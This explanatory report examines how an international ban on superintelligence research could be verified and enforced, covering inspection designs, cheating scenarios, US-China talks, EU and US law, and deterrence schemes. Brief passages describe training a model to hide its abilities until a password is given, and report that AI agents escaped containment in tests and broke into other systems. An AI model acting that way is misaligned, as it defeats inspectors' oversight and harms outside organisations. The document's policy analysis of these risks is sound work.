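A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors catch 95 per cent of false declarations but find only 20 per cent of hidden clusters. A government that knows this will build a hidden cluster, so its chance of being caught is 20 per cent. Better checking of declarations would not raise that chance.

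Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of evidence to strengthen every task. Security features inside the chips would record what the chips do. Devices outside the chips would read network traffic or measure signals such as power use. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence would supply information from people. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 88 per cent. That chance would be lower if one weakness affected several layers. For example, a government that can frighten its scientists into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

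The human layers could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expected cheats to get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Their design also leaves out small-scale computing, and so misses much of the research a ban would forbid.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses of AI. On those assumptions, they judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. A crash programme for a few key sites might take about a year.

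They prefer devices outside the chips because engineers could build them in months with older technology that both sides can examine. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The draft agreement instead relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access.

All three designs would have inspectors focus on chips, but the designs are not independent. Scher helped write the Harack report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the Baker study.

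### How to get a verdict without seeing the code

Harack and colleagues describe a way to test a company's training code without anyone reading it.

1. While the company trains a model, verified equipment turns the code, data and results into short strings of characters, which cryptographers call commitments. The strings do not reveal the files, but any change to the files would produce a different string.
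2. The company gives the strings to the inspectors.
3. Later it sends the encrypted files to a data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. A computer there recalculates the strings. If they match, the company has supplied the files it used, not a harmless substitute.
5. The computer runs the inspectors' tests and releases only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

A single yes-or-no verdict usually reveals very little, but a thousand could reveal a good deal, so the two sides would have to limit the number of tests. Even one verdict can be damaging. Harack and colleagues give the example of a hidden test of whether a military AI system recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The inspected side would want to read the tests first, but it could then cheat by writing code that passed them.

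A partial solution is for the company to hand over its commitments before it sees the tests. A company that was cheating would then have to fail a test or refuse one that looked reasonable, and refusing would attract suspicion. Harack and colleagues do not know how the bargaining over tests would end.

Inspectors also need to know what to test for. Software can check whether a training run stayed below a limit or used only listed methods, but writing a test for whether a new idea would help someone build a superintelligence is much harder. A company could also train a model to hide its best abilities until someone entered a password.

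Some of the necessary hardware exists. Several AI chips offer confidential computing, a feature meant to let people run an agreed program on private data without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. This suggests that a government and a company can run such tests when both want them to work. The pilot did not involve a hostile state, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions of confidential computing.

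The shared data centre was only an idea when Harack and colleagues published their report in July 2025, and they were not sure anyone could build one. In June 2026, Scher still listed chip-use checks among the methods that needed significant research.

### A company with one forbidden project

Imagine an AI company with 3,000 employees and 20,000 H100s, all of them declared. Twelve of its researchers secretly look for a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power. Their managers register the project as medical research.

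The false description might pass an automated review of research plans, but it would help investigators later because the company could hardly claim it had broken the rules by accident.

If the team used the company's own chips, the code review would probably reveal a new training method. Other checks would be less likely to catch it. If power meters could measure the cluster's activity to within 1 per cent, 200 chips could do undeclared work within the margin of error. Inspectors might divide the company's declared work into 1,000 parts and repeat 20 chosen at random. If the team had disguised its experiments as five of the 1,000, the inspectors would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one.

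The team could avoid most of these checks by working on eight privately owned chips, which the draft agreement would allow. Inspectors would then depend on an auditor's suspicions, a careless answer in an interview or a whistleblower. With only twelve people involved, inspectors could easily learn nothing for years.

The company is much more likely to be caught when it tries to use the discovery. A large training run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would have the code and a list of permitted methods. The company could submit false code, but then much more of its declared work would be false. If 50 of the 1,000 parts were false, inspectors who repeated 20 parts would expose the fraud about 64 per cent of the time. The company could therefore probably make its discovery in secret but would struggle to profit from it, unless it passed the method to someone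 with a hidden cluster.

### A state laboratory with a hundred chips

A military laboratory might have 30 carefully chosen staff and 100 undeclared H100 chips, which fit into thirteen servers. By the draft agreement's estimates, these chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 117 days, but a run of 10²⁶ would take 32 years. The laboratory could therefore test new methods and train modest models, but not very large ones.

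The government leaves the cluster off its register. The drafters rate compulsory reporting as very useful for finding clusters of this size, but their rating assumes the government wants to find them. If the laboratory had bought its chips openly, foreign inspectors might notice a gap in the sales records. But they would probably see only a sample of those records, and smuggled chips might not appear in them. The cluster is too small for satellites or power monitoring to detect, and code reviews and auditors cover only declared organisations.

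The inspectors' best chance of finding the laboratory is an informant or a spy. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 30 people would have about a 9 per cent chance of exposing it within three years. A foreign agency already watching the base might have a better chance. The laboratory could reduce its risk by replacing some staff with AI systems. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban, and expects them to matter more as AI takes over the research.

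If a defector reveals the location of a laboratory belonging to a country outside the Executive Council, the United States and China can jointly demand access within 24 hours. The staff could wipe their disks, but they would have trouble getting thirteen servers past officials at the gate. An undeclared cluster of 100 chips is itself a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what the researchers had been trying to learn. If the laboratory is American or Chinese, its own government can veto the inspection, and the other country would have to rely on the defector's account.

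A laboratory like this would therefore probably escape detection for years. Its government would need a larger cluster to exploit a major discovery, and could try to use a sensitive military or intelligence data centre. Under the draft agreement, these centres could receive more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, since their owners might otherwise refuse monitoring altogether. The government could hope that these lighter checks would miss the new method.

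## What do governments now say about inspecting AI?

The draft agreement could work only if the United States and China let each other's officials into data centres and laboratories. Neither has publicly offered to do so. But they began official talks on AI in 2026, and their statements give some idea of what they are willing to discuss.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. In Washington in September, they established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

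The official US and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), each cover the subject in three sentences and do not mention limits, verification or inspection. The White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers that name because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so the term does not mean that the talks are specifically about artificial superintelligence. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not explain which incidents the communication channel would cover or what information the two sides would share.

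The closest the US and China have come to inspection is a plan to compare test methods. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would describe its tests to the other, which is much less than letting the other run them.

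After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi and President Joe Biden had endorsed a narrower principle in 2024, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance because an army could change the software after they left, as Altmann warned about a similar rule.

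US and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear facilities, including the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the Chinese side raised the idea first, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*. They have not reached an agreement, but their willingness to discuss foreign visits to nuclear laboratories suggests that they might one day discuss visits to AI laboratories too.

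American analysts disagree about what the US-China AI dialogue should try to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replies that this would mistake the dialogue for an arms control negotiation. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks survive when they stay narrow and both sides find them useful.

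### Objections to limits and objections to inspectors

Trump has objected mostly to limits on AI rather than to the inspectors who would enforce them. In September he called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Before the Washington summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

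Trump sounded more flexible after Shenzhen. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". That belief gives him a reason to refuse even limits that need no inspectors.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". An international AI inspectorate would presumably count as such an effort. The day before Kratsios spoke, though, Trump had proposed international verification for biological weapons.

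Chinese officials call for global rules but oppose limits that they think would hold China back. In the same Security Council debate, the vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu urged countries to keep AI under human control and to oppose "unilateralism and protectionism" (CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*). China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. It has assigned responsibility for AI to the foreign ministry department that handles nuclear arms control, while the United States spreads that responsibility across several agencies. China therefore has an office that could negotiate verification, but this is weak evidence that it wants to.

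Russia has come closer to rejecting outside checks. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats have argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep people in control of such weapons. That would leave inspectors with no common standard to apply.

Many countries outside this group want binding rules, at least for weapons. In late 2025, more than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed a letter asking governments for international "red lines" on AI with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The signatories included former heads of state and former ministers, who no longer had the authority to commit their countries.

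These statements do not show whether the US or Chinese government would accept a limit if someone solved the problem of inspection. Neither government has yet received a formal proposal for AI inspections, so neither has made a counter-offer that might reveal its motives.

### The experts' proposals of September 2026

Two scholars, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, made the recommendations that came closest to nuclear arms control. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They published the recommendations shortly before the September summit, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

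Sisson and Jiang both worry that an AI system might malfunction and attack the other country's nuclear command network, leaving that country's leaders minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those networks or on other strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicitly prohibiting AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

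The proposals borrow from crisis management in nuclear diplomacy. The published account of them describes no inspections and no access to laboratories, data centres or code. Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Inspectors would need such a definition before they could check anything. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier paper from the Chinese side of the dialogue, Xiao also favours agreed red lines and calls transparency a foundation for managed competition.

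Neither government has publicly endorsed the recommendations. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel soon afterwards, but Bessent had already been working on one with Chinese officials. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that hotlines between the two countries are much use in a crisis. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days.

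### The calls to slow down

The most specific demands for verification in 2026 came from an AI company, Anthropic. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz (2026)). Anthropic said a pause would be useful only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms and each could verify that the others had stopped.

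The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down. The first obstacle it describes is that AI changes from month to month. Anthropic had pointed out that the world has built verification systems for other complex technologies, but governments spent years negotiating them.

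Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately asked for stronger domestic rules that month, writing that transparency laws and controls on chip exports were "not enough". He wanted mandatory testing and audits of the most advanced models, with the government blocking or reversing the release of any that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such audits would give officials access to the companies, but by the time officials could block a release, the research would be finished.

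Support for pacing extended beyond executives to employees of AI companies, who in July were signing a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. akrolsmir copied the list on 28 July and counted 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Earlier in the year, Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

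In his September essay, he argued that global pacing would require cooperation with China. He also said that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Chinese officials and state media reacted mainly to the warning and the proposed restrictions. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

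Export controls and verification conflict. A treaty based on counting chips would require China to declare all its large clusters, including any built with smuggled chips, and American officials could use that list to close the smuggling routes. China would therefore have a reason to hide chips even if it intended to obey the treaty. The United States tightened the controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. It could offer to relax the controls in exchange for an honest declaration, but that would give up part of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

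### What existing rules leave out

The European Union has given officials the strongest legal powers to examine advanced AI. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and ask for access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

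These powers do not cover most of the places where inspectors would have to enforce a research ban. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has similar gaps, as do two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

| Rules or body | Military and security work | Research |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions |
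| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Excludes "matters relating to national defence"; parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security | Excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Cover only the "non-military domain" | May assess or discuss research but cannot inspect it |

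A defence ministry could therefore pursue superintelligence without breaking either set of European rules, and a company could do much of the same work if it released nothing.

European regulators are now testing how far the research exclusion goes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Some of the agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exclusion meant the law did not cover such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

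The lawyers' argument is strongest if the escaped agents ran on unreleased models, because the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. A company already selling the model could not rely on this exclusion. The Commission might also argue that an agent loose on the internet is operating in real-world conditions, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and the developers presumably did not intend their agents to escape. The Commission's own 2025 guidelines give it some support, since they treat a general-purpose model's life as beginning with its main training run. If the companies win, EU officials may have to wait until a model is on sale before they can examine it under the Act.

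### Searches, speech and trade secrets in American law

A government that agreed to inspections would also have to make them lawful at home. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. To get one, they must show that they chose the site under a neutral plan, but they do not have to suspect a violation. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries. In 2015 it counted four (alcohol, firearms, mining and scrapyards) and declined to add hotels. AI companies would have a good case that they do not belong on the list either, unless Congress first regulated them much more heavily.

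Congress dealt with this problem for chemical weapons in the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the owner refuses consent, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection they need a criminal search warrant, so they must show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a violation. A similar rule for AI would make the draft agreement's 24-hour deadline hard to meet, especially if the accusation came from a foreign spy whose government would not let him testify. These rules protect private owners. The government can consent to a search of its own military laboratories, so the obstacle there is political.

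Limits on research also raise a free speech question under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that it probably covers the algorithms used to train AI, since people write and discuss them. They think it probably does not cover a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because these instruct a machine and communicate nothing to a reader. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project in the 1990s. The government required a licence to publish it abroad, and federal courts sided with him. That ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

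Mark and Scher consider two policies, which would face different tests in court. One would let the government classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act already does for nuclear weapons research, including work by private scientists. An order forbidding publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts almost always reject. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

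In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge that nuclear information met this standard, and the judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher point out that the judge had evidence of what hydrogen bombs could do. Nobody has shown comparable destruction by AI, so a court might regard the danger as speculative. Supporters of a ban want it in place before such evidence exists, so they would have to go to court when their case was weakest.

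The other policy would require developers to get a licence before they train or release a model. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more receptive to this if the licensing agency has clear standards, decides quickly, has to justify any refusal and allows appeals to a judge. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software based on what it does, including restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns. In 2010 the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Congress would have to pass a law creating the licensing power, since courts do not let agencies assume major powers on their own. Even then, Mark and Scher fear that the usual procedures for making regulations would be too slow for AI.

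A research ban would combine elements of both policies. A cap on the size of training runs restricts what people do with machines and would probably fare best in court. A rule against working out or sharing a better training method is much closer to a restriction on speech. Classifying the research would also make verification harder, because the government would have to show foreign inspectors information that most Americans could not legally see.

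Trade secrets are the easiest of these obstacles to deal with by law, though possibly the most expensive. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that they can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it had promised to protect. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority, but that ban doesn't cover international inspectors, who don't work for the American government. The 1998 chemical weapons law therefore lets companies sue the United States for losses that international inspectors cause. Under a similar law for AI, taxpayers could face very large claims if an American company's training methods reached the Chinese government through the inspectors.

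## What else would strong limits on research need in order to hold?

A government that discovers a hidden laboratory still has to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, studied this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He argued that the risk of discovery alone does not deter cheating, because a government will still cheat if it expects to discourage, dodge or absorb the response.

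*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the responses to treaty violations that Iklé considered. Iklé expected economic and political penalties to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and he thought international outrage faded too quickly to be a lasting punishment. A military response could restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty, but a country that expected nothing worse would risk very little by cheating, since it would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught. Iklé therefore wanted responses that left the violator worse off, such as a large arms build-up, though the injured country would have to accept the cost and a more intense arms race.

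These responses fit a research ban poorly. A country can answer hidden missiles by building its own, but if it answers a hidden superintelligence project by restarting its own research, there will be two dangerous projects instead of one. Governments also can't make scientists forget a discovery. A response therefore has to stop the work before it succeeds, so speed matters more than severity.

### The time available

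A response arrives in time only if:

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < time from violation to dangerous result

Nuclear inspectors already plan around a limit of this kind. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, the same materials in used reactor fuel within three months, and less dangerous uranium within a year. These goals roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA bases them on the assumption that the country has already built its secret workshops and tested its methods.

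Nobody can set such goals confidently for AI, because a research breakthrough can shorten the time available. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations with known methods, and that a government has 800 hidden H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, the training would take about ten years. If the government's researchers then found a method that needed a tenth of the computation, it would take about one year.

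| Event | Months after training starts |
|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence agency receives a credible report | 5 |
| The agency confirms the location | 7 |
| Other governments accept the evidence and choose a response | 9 |
| They disable or seize the chips | 10 |
| Training ends | 12 |

The response succeeds with two months to spare. If the new method needed a twentieth of the computation, training would end after six months, before the agency had confirmed the location. The other governments would not know which case they faced, because the method is secret. Sanctions that took a year to hurt would be too late in both cases.

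The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink while everyone obeys the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a research pause during which the leading country and a rival six months behind keep adding computing power. If the rival secretly resumed research on the first day, it would catch up in 12 months. It would take longer than six months because it relies heavily on copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. If it resumed after one year, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7. A response that took ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

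Gan also calculates how much detection would deter cheating. In his example, a country values the agreement at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the other side catches a cheat in time with probability *p*, and a race follows, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* = 2.5

In the model, a detection probability of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. As the time available shrinks, the two sides have to spend more on monitoring to maintain that probability, and after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what they gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months. The payoffs are invented, and the model ignores the secrets that inspectors might learn. A government that cheated despite the deterrent would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so people who expect one success to be fatal would want a much higher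 chance of detection.

Governments could gain time by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The paper proposes keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, even though this would let a violator move faster.

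### From sanctions to air strikes

Under the draft agreement, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the US-China Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

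Any member may take such action on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that never signed. It must try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short, keep the action proportionate, and publicly state what would end it. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext to overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters want the treaty to spell this out so that violators know what to expect. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in either case.

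Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a way to limit AI research without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes it, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. This threat works only if states can see each other's projects, so *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secret or heavily protected sites, such as data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

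In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more elaborate scheme called Plan A. The United States and China would slow AI development, and each would put its new data centres outside its own borders, so that the other could destroy them without attacking its territory. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Mongolia as a site for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones. Each country could also switch off the other's chips remotely.

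Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether either country would use these powers. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence could therefore prevent enforcement under Plan A. The plan also lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033, so a race that would have lasted a year could be over in about two weeks. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might eventually bomb a cheating country's data centres without human approval. Hesitation would then no longer prevent enforcement, but no person would have a final chance to notice a mistake before the attack.

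### False alarms and self-appointed judges

If violations were rare, many accusations would be false. Suppose that intelligence agencies investigate 1,000 suspicious buildings, two of which hide forbidden projects. They recognise a real project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an innocent site only 1 per cent of the time. They will make about twelve accusations, and about ten will be false. An inspection could clear up many of these cases, but under the draft agreement it would need the consent of the whole Executive Council.

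Governments have acted on disputed evidence before. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, but it failed to persuade its critics of the link. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a poison known as "yellow rain", and many friendly governments concluded they could not trust American evidence. Roberts adds that other countries may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violator.

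The most serious danger is war between nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage slow AI development without bloodshed only if the threatened leaders already believe them. A leader who misses or doubts the warning may press on and provoke an attack. But an unrestrained race also raises the risk of war, so doing nothing is not necessarily safer.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. This is a fair answer if the target really is making such a bid, but the attacker would decide whether it was.

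The draft agreement only partly solves that problem. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against an American strike, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Smaller countries could not do this unless they gained a seat.

### States that never join

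A ban that covered only the leading countries would eventually lose its value. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years.

Countries outside the agreement could do harm without building a superintelligence. As MIRI explains, they could hire researchers who wanted to escape the ban, host secret work for member countries, or discover methods that let others use fewer chips. Their companies could also undercut firms that had to pay for inspections, and those firms would lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement.

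MIRI's proposal relies mainly on denying chips to countries that refuse to join. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands would control TSMC's factories and ASML, the Dutch company that is the only supplier of the machines for printing advanced chips. Chips wear out, so a country that could not replace them would slowly lose its computing capacity. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers and help with the cost of monitoring. Those that refused would face import bans on their AI services, and researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

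North Korea shows the limits of such pressure. MIRI cites the severe sanctions that followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. The sanctions may have discouraged imitators, which would be a success for a treaty that can survive one violator, but a ban on superintelligence might not. Roberts found few cases in which outsiders had brought a determined violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

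The draft agreement also lets members leave with 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must help neutralise its large chip clusters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, so that if a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to rival the leaders, members could withdraw quickly enough to stay ahead. Finke notes that a company has built a leading data centre in about that time. The shorter period would make joining less frightening but give the remaining members less time to react.

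Finke assumes that loss of reputation would be the main penalty for a great power that broke the agreement. He proposes that members accept limits for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The fixed period gives governments a reason to stay in the agreement, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race.

### A world authority

All these schemes leave enforcement to individual governments, which have their own interests and armies. Altmann hoped for a gradual move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force, because national armed forces could hardly tolerate the inspections he thought necessary. He did not design the institutions, but they would include international courts to prosecute the individuals responsible for violations and a common force strong enough to stop or punish illegal attacks.

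The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a related conclusion in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. For example, physicists might have found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Banning the materials would have been hopeless, and a few people in any large population would have used them to set off explosions.

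Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological development would at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He thought that stabilising a vulnerable world would generally require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. As an extreme example of such policing, he described a device that everyone would wear, with cameras and microphones that software would monitor continuously. He acknowledged that such powers could serve a tyranny, and he did not claim to have proved his hypothesis.

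Superintelligence would fit Bostrom's extreme case if anyone could build it on a home computer. The AI agreement's drafters use that prospect to defend a research ban. They argue that if algorithms keep improving, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. Restricting thousands of researchers now could avoid the need to monitor billions of computer owners. This argument works only if the ban stops algorithms from improving. If the ban only slows progress, governments might end up monitoring both researchers and computer owners.

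### The danger from the enforcers

A world authority might be worse than the technology it controlled. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* that free neighbours help bring down dictatorships, because people can compare their lives with those abroad and sometimes escape. A world dictatorship would have no neighbours, so it might last indefinitely. Someone who fears permanent tyranny as much as extinction could reasonably reject Bostrom's remedy even if his hypothesis were true.

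The drafters of the AI agreement reply that doing nothing also concentrates power. They expect that, without a ban, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This supports stopping the technology, but it does not show that the inspectors' powers would be safe. The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to avoid a central authority. Each country would regulate its own companies and publish its research methods so that others could check them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's developers, argues that this openness would also make it harder for a small group to gain power unnoticed. Forethought objects that the openness would help China catch up, and that a Chinese victory after the deal collapsed could produce a single global dictator.

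Governments could also abuse inspection powers at home, including the draft agreement's job tracking and interviews. The drafters expect that penalties may need to be severe, and raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could use the same records and charges against a scientist who had criticised it. In 1980 the Soviet Union silenced the physicist Andrei Sakharov, one of its most eminent researchers, by banishing him to a closed city without trial.

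Democracies have also stretched such powers. A 1951 law lets American officials forbid inventors to publish or even use inventions that affect national security. Over the decades, officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography, which now protects online banking.

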